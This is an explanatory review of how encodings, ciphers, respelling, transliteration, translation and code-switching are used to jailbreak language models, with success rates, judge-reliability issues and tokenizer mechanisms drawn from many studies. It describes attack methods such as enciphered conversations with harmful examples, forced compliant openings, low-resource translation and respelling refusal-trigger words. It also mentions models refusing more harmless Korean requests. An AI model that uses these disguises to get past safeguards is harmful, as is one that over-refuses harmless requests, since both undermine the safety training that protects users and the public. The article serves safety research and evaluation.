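# How encodings, transliteration and language switching combine in jailbreaks of language models

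## Languages, scripts, encodings and the training that teaches refusal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. Many jailbreaks add a fictional story or a claim of authority to the request. Others disguise the request, changing its form but keeping its meaning. The attacker encodes it, misspells it, writes it in another script, translates it or mixes languages. The model can often still read the result, and it sometimes answers a request it would have refused in plain English. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a taxonomy of the related attacks that override an application's instructions, attributes the weakness to the gap between what defenses inspect and what the model can read.

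### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets a little better at predicting each next piece of text. To predict well, the model has to learn spelling, grammar, facts and a fair amount of translation. It also learns from whatever harmful material the text contains. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason developers put models through safety training before release.

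The training that teaches refusal is a form of fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of adjustment. It usually begins with example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and the model learns to imitate the replies. Then, for training on preferences, people or another model compare two replies to the same request and prefer the refusal if the request is harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict these preferences, and its scores are used to train the first. Direct preference optimization trains the first model directly on the compared pairs, without the second model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence and adds that models trained this way can still produce unsafe text. The model learns from examples rather than from a rule about harm, so researchers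 have to test how far its refusals extend beyond those examples.

The examples that teach a model to refuse are mostly ordinary English prose. According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, safety training rarely takes place in other languages, and where it does, it covers a handful that have plenty of text. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) finds the same slant in open safety-training datasets and explains why it persists. Recruiting native speakers willing to write harmful requests is slow and expensive, and a well-trained model tends to refuse to translate such requests for a training set. The result is mismatched generalization, in which the model's abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training does not cover.

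The shortage is worst for low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Afrikaans and Kiswahili each make up 0.0095% of the archive, and isiXhosa makes up 0.0007%.

### Tokens, activations and guard models

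Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. The vocabulary reflects which character sequences were frequent in a large sample of text, so a common English word is often a single token, while a misspelling or a word in a less common script tends to be split into several. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) notes that non-English scripts need more tokens, so a limit of 768 tokens per reply cut off more of the non-English replies. This affects measurements of harmfulness, because a truncated answer looks less specific, and so less harmful, than the full one.

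A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers update these lists, mixing in information from other tokens, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A refusal is a reply whose opening tokens amount to "I can't help with that". Researchers can record the activations and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to test whether they carry information such as whether the request is harmful. They can also look for a refusal direction, along which the activations for refused and answered requests differ. These tools can help show whether a model represents a disguised request as harmful but answers it anyway, or doesn't represent it as harmful at all.

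Many products add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Giarrusso and colleagues give Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool as examples. A disguised request must then get past both the guard and the main model, which may fail for different reasons because a small guard may be unable to read text that the main model reads easily. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers or both, and wants evaluators to test the two separately.

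### Five disguises and one sentence about the weather

Encoding rewrites text by a reversible rule, character by character or in blocks. A letter-shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Base64, which software uses to send files as plain text, turns every three bytes into four characters. Respelling changes only some characters, through typos, digits in place of letters, or look-alike symbols. Transliteration writes a language in another script by sound, as when someone types Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. Translation expresses the same meaning in another language. Code-switching uses two or more languages within one text, and is also called code-mixing, especially when the languages mix within a sentence.

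| Form | The sentence | What changes | What stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain English | The weather is very good today | | |
| Encoding, letters shifted by 13 | Gur jrngure vf irel tbbq gbqnl | Every letter | Word lengths, word order, exact wording once decoded |
| Encoding, Base64 | VGhlIHdlYXRoZXIgaXMgdmVyeSBnb29kIHRvZGF5 | Every character and all word boundaries | Exact wording once decoded |
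| Respelling | The we4ther is vrey g00d tody | A few characters | Language, script, grammar |
| Translation into Hindi | आज मौसम बहुत अच्छा है | Vocabulary, grammar and, here, script | Meaning |
| Transliteration of the Hindi | Aaj mausam bahut achha hai | Script | Hindi words and grammar |
| Code-switching, Hindi and English | Aaj weather bahut achha hai | Part of the vocabulary | Hindi grammar, Latin script |

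Encoding and translation are nearly opposites. Base64 text doesn't look like language, but anyone who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. The Hindi sentence contains no English words and puts the verb at the end. No rule can recover the exact English wording, but a Hindi reader can understand the sentence without decoding it.

The Hindi rows also show that disguises can depend on one another. An English request must be translated into Hindi before it can be written in romanized Hindi, so the effect of transliteration is the difference between the two Hindi rows. A study that compares romanized Hindi with the English original attributes the combined effect of translation and transliteration to transliteration alone. The code-switched row has the same problem, since most of its words are both Hindi and romanized.

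Most romanized or mixed-language text has nothing to do with attacks. Millions of people in South Asia, the Arab world and elsewhere type their own language in Latin letters, often because the keyboard makes it easier, and bilingual speakers habitually switch languages mid-sentence. They write to chatbots this way too. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, describes users as commonly alternating between languages; one asks in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction", leaving only that word in English. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), 42 participants each held two conversations with a chatbot, and the share who switched languages at least once ranged from 28% to 67%, depending on the chatbot and the topic. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) reports an experiment in which Hindi–English bilinguals preferred a chatbot that could also switch languages. A filter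 that treats Base64 as suspicious affects few ordinary users because hardly anyone chats in it, but the same filter applied to romanized Hindi would mostly flag harmless messages.

### What an attack success rate counts

Studies of jailbreaks nearly all report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered rather than refused. The judge is a person or, far more often, a program. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version, in which the attacker gets up to K replies per request:

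attack success rate = (requests with at least one reply that the judge passes) ÷ (all requests)

Repeated attempts can greatly raise an attack's success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. When someone tries the same request in many languages or encodings and counts it as answered if any of them works, some of the increase in success rate comes simply from making more attempts.

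The judge's criterion for success matters even more. The simplest judge searches the reply for listed refusal phrases and counts the jailbreak as successful if it finds none. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, because a reply can avoid every listed phrase and still contain nothing useful. Toxicity classifiers make different errors, because a rude reply may not answer the request and a dangerous one may be polite. Phrase lists are still used: *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses one with 30 phrases as its primary judge for some 215,000 replies, though it also reports results from a model judge.

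Stricter judges require an answer to be both harmful and relevant. StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark, gives a refusal zero. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is (c), then scores it as (s + c − 2) ÷ 8. If a reply must score above 0.5 to count, its two ratings must add up to at least seven.

Nguyen and colleagues applied both kinds of judge to the same attack. They translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages (Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani), put them to three small open models and turned the replies back into English, which made 150 cases. There were 144 successes by phrase matching, 94 by a trained classifier and 4 by a model applying the StrongREJECT rule. Translation ranked first of eight attacks by phrase matching and last by the StrongREJECT rule. Much of the gap arose because 31 of 50 final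 replies from one model, Vicuna, were just the request translated into English. Disguised requests are prone to this kind of false success because the model can treat translating or decoding the request as the task. The models are small and the researchers did not check the StrongREJECT judge against human labels, so its 2.7% success rate is not an estimate of how often translation works in general.

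Encoded requests also mislead judges. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that using a guard model as the judge inflated the apparent success of encoding and code attacks by 41–68%. The guard reads both the request and the reply, and it flags harmful intent even when the reply doesn't complete the task.

Strong general models disagree widely when they are used as judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five recent models from different companies rate the same 6,840 attempts, and the share they called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. The study counted a jailbreak only when four of the five agreed. Mu compared six published judges with human labels. JailbreakBench's judge gives one overall verdict. On a dataset with the refusals already removed, about a third of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels. The best of the six,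 JADES, splits each request into sub-questions and wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed replies as successes. Both of Mu's datasets are in English.

### Judging answers the judge reads badly

The model judge may misread replies in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in ten languages, run jointly by AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries. The model judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. Disagreement stayed within 5% in Kiswahili, which has far less text online than Japanese, so the amount of text does not fully explain the differences. The most common disagreement was over replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The judge often passed these as acceptable, which makes an attack look weaker than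 it is, the opposite of the error that phrase matching produces.

In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a model judge and native speakers agreed closely on which replies were safe in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. But researchers often do not check their judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used model judges on several languages or on languages with little text. Eight had no comparison with human or reference labels, and others checked the judge only in English.

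A third label, for replies that are nonsense or off topic, removes part of the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o as a judge, which labelled 33 of a small model's Javanese replies unsafe and 139 invalid. It labelled none of the model's English replies invalid. With only "refused" and "answered" to choose from, a judge would have had to count each of those 139 replies as one or the other.

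The usual remedy is back-translation, in which a machine translator turns the reply into English and the judge scores the English. Researchers also use back-translation to check their translated prompts. Marx and Dunaiski translated prompts into four African languages and back, compared the result with the original on three similarity measures, and kept only prompts that scored more than one standard deviation above the average on all three. This left 47 of 314 single-message prompts. But the check tests both translations at once, so a mistake on the way back can cause a good prompt to be rejected, and an overly literal translation goes unnoticed if the translator reverses the error.

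Native speakers then repaired and continued a set of longer conversations that had passed the same filter, and success in isiZulu rose from 49% to 62%. Marx and Dunaiski take this as evidence that poor translation had limited the attack's success. But success in English also rose, by 15 points, with no translation involved, so at least some of the gain probably came from a person adapting to the model's replies.

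### One weakness or several?

These disguises might all exploit the same weakness. If the only problem is that safety training covers too few kinds of text, any unfamiliar form should help an attacker, adding a second disguise should help little more, and broader training might protect against all of them at once.

Translation alone seems to affect some models much more than others. Neuwinger and colleagues gave current open models 200 harmful requests in English and in translation into dozens of languages, and used the same strict judge throughout. With translation, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% against Olmo 3.1, barely changed against Qwen3.5 (0.5% to 0.4%), and fell from 13.0% to 5.3% against Llama 3.3. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which draws on 1.9 million replies in ten languages, found only a weak link between mistranslation and the safety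 gap between languages, and concluded that the gap has several interconnected causes. Encodings and odd spellings could add other causes, in the tokenizer or the guard. If they do, combining two techniques may get past defenses that would stop either alone, provided the model can still understand the request.

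## Why safety training reaches fewer kinds of text than pretraining

Mismatched generalization is the usual explanation for these jailbreaks. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed it in *Jailbroken* (2023) and tested it on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3.

### The argument from coverage

Pretraining text is far more varied than the examples used in safety training. It includes some Base64, Morse code and languages that few people write online, so a large enough model learns to read a little of each. The fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions then generalizes widely, and GPT-4 will follow an instruction written in Base64. Models also learn to refuse through fine-tuning, but Wei and colleagues think the examples probably include nothing as unnatural as a Base64 request, and that the model fails to refuse because the input is so unlike them. The model can therefore read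 and carry out requests in some kinds of text where it has never learned to refuse them.

The argument holds only if instruction following generalizes to more kinds of text than refusal does, even though a model learns both from a limited set of examples. Wei and colleagues infer this from how the models behave, and could confirm it only indirectly because GPT-4 and Claude are proprietary. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) later recast the argument in terms of the domains of language that each training stage covers.

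### When refusing competes with other goals

Wei and colleagues propose a second cause, competing objectives, which can operate in plain English. A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these goals conflict. In one attack, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with cheerful agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless. It then answers the request because refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests under this attack, and 2 of 32 when the required opening was just "Hello!".

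Results from the three models are some evidence that the two causes are separate. The strongest role-play attack, which relies on competing objectives, got answers to 97% of requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% from GPT-4 and none from Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play. Base64 reversed the ranking, with 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude, so the training that apparently protected Claude from role-play attacks did not protect it from Base64.

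In practice the causes often combine, as they do in the Base64 test. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests, the 34% reported above, when the attack encoded the request and also asked for an encoded reply. It answered 3 when only the request was encoded, 2 when only the reply was, and 1 with no attack. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the words a model has already written affect whether it goes on to refuse, which is also why the cheerful opening works. Unfamiliar input alone therefore accounts for little of the best-known Base64 result, though the difference between 3 answers and 1 is too small to show how much.

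### A model has to read the disguise first

If the weakness lies where ability extends further than refusal, a disguise that the model can't read should fail. The prediction can be written as a product:

share of requests answered = share the model can read × share it answers out of those it can read

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read Base64. It gave unclear replies to 29 of the 32 requests and answered one, the same number as in plain English. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies to Base64 and answered 11 requests. With the alphabet shifted by 13 places, GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 20 requests, refused 7 and answered 5. It answered fewer requests because it so often failed to read the text. Of its 12 clear replies, 5 were harmful, a slightly higher proportion than with Base64.

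Wei and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that bigger models would not fix the problem. A more capable model can read more kinds of text, and safety training covers them only if developers extend it to match. They suggested that a successor to GPT-4 might reliably follow instructions written in a shifted alphabet, which would give it a weakness that GPT-4 mostly lacked. They also concluded that safety mechanisms, including filters, need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Scale would not remove competing objectives either, because that conflict comes from what the training rewards.

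### Ciphers and rare languages in 2023

Two other studies from 2023 tested the idea at larger scale. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) held whole conversations in cipher. Their system, CipherChat, explained a cipher to the model and showed it three enciphered exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. It then sent an enciphered request and used a simple program to decode the model's reply.

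Tests by Yuan and colleagues fit the prediction that a disguise must be readable to the model. Human raters checked 50 replies per cipher for whether they were natural and relevant. GPT-4 passed on 100% with ASCII codes (a number for each letter), 94% with a letter-shift cipher, 86% with Morse code and 24% with a reversed alphabet. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed on 48% with ASCII and none with the other three. When English requests about crime were enciphered, 73% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe with the letter shift, 68% with ASCII and 55% with Morse code. The rate was 1% when the request and the harmful examples were in plain English. Ciphers that the team made up by scrambling the alphabet did not work, even with more than ten examples.

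The harmful examples complicate the result because they also prompt the model to imitate a misbehaving assistant. In one variant, the secret code was only a pretense and all the text was in plain English, yet 71% of GPT-4's replies were still unsafe. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, the unsafe rate fell to 1% for that variant, 2% for ASCII, 26% for the letter shift and 40% for Morse code. These lower figures are better estimates of the effect of encoding, and they suggest that it was large for Morse code and almost zero for ASCII. A model's ability to read an encoding was also not enough to produce unsafe replies, since Claude 2 held sensible conversations in ASCII 96% of the time and gave no unsafe replies.

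Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, gave them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. The attack needed no examples or role-play. The table shows six of their thirteen conditions. Its last column is the number of requests answered divided by the number either answered or refused, which roughly estimates the second factor in the product above.

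| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, out of clear replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Hmong | 28.8% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |

Zulu was the most effective single language, although GPT-4 refused least in Hmong. Hmong was less effective because two thirds of the replies were unclear. In these, GPT-4 often named the language or translated the request instead of acting on it. Attacks worked best in a language that the model could read fairly well and seldom refused in.

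Yong and colleagues also counted a request as answered if any of the four low-resource languages worked, which gave 79%. People usually quote this figure, but it mostly reflects each request having four tries. If success in each language were independent, the separate rates would combine to 84%. The same count gave 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11% for four with plenty.

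Base64 worked on one of the 520 requests. Yong and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-4 than Wei and colleagues did, and they suspect that OpenAI had added protection against Base64. A developer can apparently protect a model against one way of disguising a request but not another. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found the language gap in other models as well. All four models it tested gave more unsafe replies in every non-English language tested than in English.

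### Does refusal carry over from one language to another?

Developers can't write safety examples in every language, so it matters whether safety training in one language also protects others. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage of training at which a gap appears between high-resource and low-resource languages. They measured the share of relevant replies that were harmful. Before any safety training, Meta's Llama 2 was about equally harmful in five high-resource languages (77%) and five low-resource ones (80%). In the version that Meta had trained for chat and safety, the figures were 36% and 57%. The gap emerged because safety training had worked better in the high-resource languages, as the coverage argument predicts.

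Shen and colleagues' next experiment fits that argument less well. They safety-trained Llama 2 themselves, using the same examples translated into all the languages so that each had equal coverage. There was still a gap, at 57% against 71% after supervised fine-tuning and 66% against 78% after reinforcement learning. Part of the trouble with reinforcement learning was the model that scored the replies. It picked the better of two replies 63% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

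Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is in pretraining, where the model learns too little of a language to benefit from safety examples in it. Their direct evidence for this is weak. When they repeated the supervised training on a version of Llama 2 that had received extra multilingual pretraining, the share of harmful responses fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change.

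A language can have a higher harmful share among relevant replies and still be a less effective attack. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 had weaker refusals in the low-resource languages, but it understood them so badly that it gave a relevant reply to only 37% of requests, compared with 91% in the high-resource languages. Multiplying each group's average relevance rate by its average harmful share gives harmful answers to roughly 21% of all requests in the low-resource languages and 32% in the high-resource ones.

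Fine-tuning can also undo safety training, and this loss does spread between languages. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small open models on 100 harmful examples in a single language. When the examples were in English, unsafe replies from Qwen-2 rose from 0% to 51% in English, from 0% to 49% in Chinese and from 9% to 40% in Bengali. The parameters that mattered most for this change overlapped by 62% to 91% between English and four other languages, compared with 36% for harmless English data. Grafting the changed parameters onto a version of Llama 3.1 that others had adapted to Turkish raised its unsafe replies in Turkish from 3% to 19%, although the parameters had been found without using Turkish.

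So refusal in different languages seems to rely partly on a shared mechanism, which makes it odd that training this mechanism in English protects other languages so unevenly. Text in some languages may trigger it only weakly. Damaging the mechanism would then affect refusal in every language, while strengthening it would mostly help the languages that already trigger it strongly. The experiment can't confirm this because it measured only how refusal is lost.

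In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) created the gap deliberately. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on harmless instructions in Newari, a language of Nepal that the original model did not recognize, and trained other copies on two artificial languages. Five such models gave unsafe answers to between 28 and 44 of 100 harmful requests in English, and to between 44 and 67 in the new language. There are no figures for the original model on the same requests, so we can't tell from the English results how much the new training weakened refusals. But each model's refusals were weaker in its new language than in English, as mismatched generalization predicts. However, every request in the training set received an answer, so the models may have learned to always answer in that language.

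### Larger models and broader safety data

Newer experiments suggest that how well safety training transfers between languages depends heavily on the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety training in high-resource languages alone left Google's Gemma-2-9B with an attack success rate of 1.2% on a translated set of harmful requests. With the same approach, Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, had rates of 5.9% on that set and 23.4% on another, MultiJail. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal did not reliably transfer from English, and tried training on refusals in 12 European languages instead. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept strong safety behavior with little loss of performance, but smaller models struggled, especially when data was scarce.

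Evidence from inside the models points the same way for the languages with the least text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that, in most pairings of a model with Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, less than 10% of the internal refusal signal for English requests survived. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusal directions transferred well from languages with at least partial safety training, but not from those where it had largely failed. A model that fails to refuse may still recognize the harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) could still detect harmfulness in the activations for languages in which refusals had dropped. More safety examples might therefore only need to strengthen the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

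Some models comply with harmful requests less often in Korean than in English, and others more often. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared the two languages on 14 recent models. For short, direct requests, closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied 6 points more often. Refusals of harmless requests also rose in Korean, in some cases to about double, so some of the added caution was indiscriminate. Korean is also an easy case for safety training because it has a large presence online.

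*LSR* (2026) tested four West African languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, and found a much worse result. Refusals of harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%. The two findings may well be compatible, since results depend so much on the model and the language, but together they rule out a general claim that the gap has closed.

There is less evidence on encodings. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger two could handle encoded conversation, which made them less safe, while the smallest could not. This is much as Wei and colleagues had predicted. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) gives some reason to think that safety training can reach ciphers. Across four simple ciphers, Claude exactly decoded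 an average of 71% of harmless texts but only 46% of harmful instructions. Unless the harmful texts were harder to decode, Claude understood some of them well enough to withhold an exact decoding.

### What the coverage argument can't predict

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) gives a formal argument that some gap will always remain. It splits a prompt into a concept, which fixes the subject, and a query, which is the wording around it. The paper assumes that pretraining has taught the model harmful answers about some concepts and that safety training makes those answers less likely without erasing them. If the attacker can vary the query enough, some wording will then shift probability back to the harmful answers. The proof shows that such wordings exist, but it doesn't identify them or show whether, for example, Zulu works better than Morse code.

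Mismatched generalization has a similar limitation. It can explain a successful disguise as text that safety training didn't cover, and a failed one as text that safety training did cover or that the model couldn't read. Unless a study measures reading and refusing separately, almost any result fits the theory. Studies that label unclear replies are therefore more useful than those that report only a success rate.

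The theory also does not predict what happens when an attacker adds a second change. In Lee and colleagues' main test, the English prompts wrapped each request in a jailbreak such as a role-play. Translating these prompts into Korean lowered the open models' harm scores by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, although translating requests without a jailbreak had made the same models comply more. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because their testers had refined the wording in English against American models, and translation made it less effective.

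A second disguise can help only so much, because the model must still be able to read the request as well as be willing to answer it. GPT-4 gave clear replies to 70% of Yong and colleagues' Zulu requests and answered 53%. If the unclear replies mean that it failed to read the request, a second disguise that eliminated every refusal could raise success to 70% at most. If that disguise also made half of the readable requests unreadable, success would fall to 35%. In Italian, GPT-4 gave clear replies to nearly everything and refused 99% of the requests, so a second disguise could raise success much more.

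## How respelling and transliteration change the tokens a model reads

A respelled word can look nearly the same to a person but give the model a completely different sequence of tokens. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, argue that this change in tokens is the root cause of a class of jailbreaks, and their experiments support part of that claim.

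### One word in three spellings

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) describe in *Adversarial Tokenization*. The vocabulary starts as single characters. Byte-pair encoding finds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a large sample of text, adds the merged pair as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text.

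"Design" is common enough in English that tokenizers normally merge its letters into a single token. "Dezain", which Aswal and Jaiswal give as an example of spelling by sound in text messages, is rare, so its letters merge only into fragments. These vary between tokenizers but might be "de", "z" and "ain". The model has learned about each fragment from other text that contains it. "De" is a common word in French and Spanish, and "ain" ends "train" and "again", so neither has much to do with design.

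Hindi has borrowed the same word and writes it as डिज़ाइन, which a computer stores as seven characters. GPT-4's tokenizer uses about one token per character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, according to Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. At that rate, the word would take about seven tokens.

A typo can have the same effect as a deliberate respelling. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect model behavior, gives the example of "doctor" typed as "doctro". It found that such errors disrupt models more when the tokenizer stores many whole words, because the typo splits a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split the two spellings more similarly.

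Models get a lot of practice matching different tokens to the same word, because even a correctly spelled word can be tokenized in several ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, a leading space or a neighboring punctuation mark. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens to write them, and the model has to learn that all 16 are the same word.

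Transliteration can reduce or increase fragmentation, depending on the tokenizer. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi in Devanagari takes 4.8 times as many tokens as the same content in English, and writing the Hindi in Latin letters cuts its token count by 60%. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary, Devanagari takes only 1.6 times as many tokens as English, and romanizing increases the count by 8%. With Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, romanizing increases it by 76%. If fragmentation explains why jailbreaks work, the effect of transliteration should therefore differ between models.

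### How a model puts the word back together

A model can usually recover a word from its fragments. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they compared the activations at the last fragment with the vector the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. By layer 15 of 32, the closest vector was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. With typos instead, the figure was about 40%. In both tests, the word became harder to recover from the activations in later layers, possibly because the model had moved on to predicting the next token.

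In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that most of this happens in the second layer of the same model. The layer's attention part, which moves information between tokens, passes a weak signal from the earlier fragments to the last one. The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, then combines that signal with the last fragment.

The effect of splitting a word depends on which fragments result, not just how many. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model makes nearly the same predictions as it does for the whole word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" or "iet" next, as though the "d" began "draft" or "diet". A fragment with strong associations can lead the model away from the intended word. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports a similar case in which "import", split into "im" and "port",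 had a similarity of only 0.13 to the whole word, on a scale where identical directions score 1.

The rest of the sentence helps too, since few words besides "design" would fit in "the chair has a simple dezain". Kaplan and colleagues gave the model the 100 tokens before each word, and recovery was slightly worse without them. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer, that seem to repair typos using nearby words. Its method can't fully separate these from heads that typos disrupt.

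### The same letters in different tokens

Respelling a word changes both its letters and its tokens. Geh and colleagues separated the two changes by keeping every letter and changing only how the text was split into tokens. Llama 3 normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", for instance, but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word. Almost none of these alternative splits appear in training. The model still answered ordinary quiz questions written with them, though its accuracy fell gradually as the split moved further from the standard one.

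Changing how a request is split into tokens also weakened refusals. Geh and colleagues searched for splits of harmful requests that made a compliant reply more likely, and scored the replies from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT rule. On one set of requests, the average score rose from 0.02 to 0.28 for a small Llama 3 model, from 0.02 to 0.15 for Gemma 2 and from 0.02 to 0.21 for OLMo 2. They suggest that safety training makes harmful answers less likely mainly for the standard split and works less well on others, which is mismatched generalization at the level of tokens.

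This is the clearest evidence that tokenization alone can weaken refusal, since neither the spelling nor the language changes. The models had only 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the search selected splits that weakened refusal, so a chance misspelling would probably do less. Ordinary chatbot users also can't choose the split, because the software tokenizes what they type, so they can produce unusual tokens only by changing the text.

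### Three versions of 460 requests

Aswal and Jaiswal took 460 harmful requests from three published datasets and wrote each one in three ways. The English version presents the request as a hypothetical scenario. The code-mixed version puts most of the scenario into Hindi in Latin letters and usually leaves the sensitive words in English. For the third version, they respelled key words phonetically by hand, changing four or five tokens per prompt on average. A judge model scored whether each reply was harmful and whether it was relevant to the original request.

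Respelling made the code-mixed requests more successful against Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, but not against Gemma or Mistral. It rarely seemed to stop Llama from interpreting the requests, since 95% of the replies that weren't refusals were relevant. Aswal and Jaiswal therefore examined Llama's internals to find out why it didn't refuse requests it could interpret.

They began with input attribution, which estimates how much each part of a prompt contributes to a chosen output. The output here was a refusal, typically beginning "I cannot provide". Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input, moves in small steps to the real one and adds up how much each token changes the result along the way:

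contribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x

Here x is the numerical form of the prompt, b is the blank input and F is the model's score for the refusal. The tokens' contributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the refusal scores for the prompt and the blank input. A token with a high contribution pushes the model toward refusing. The same calculation works on the activations of any layer.

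In the English version of the example that Aswal and Jaiswal print, "hate" and "speech" had high scores from the input through layer 16, and "discrimination" did through layer 8. The code-mixed version kept these words in English and showed a similar pattern. In the respelled version, "hate" became "haet", which the tokenizer split into "ha" and "et", and these fragments had little influence on refusal. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that ordinary code-mixing may leave the words that trigger refusal intact, while respelling breaks them into harmless pieces.

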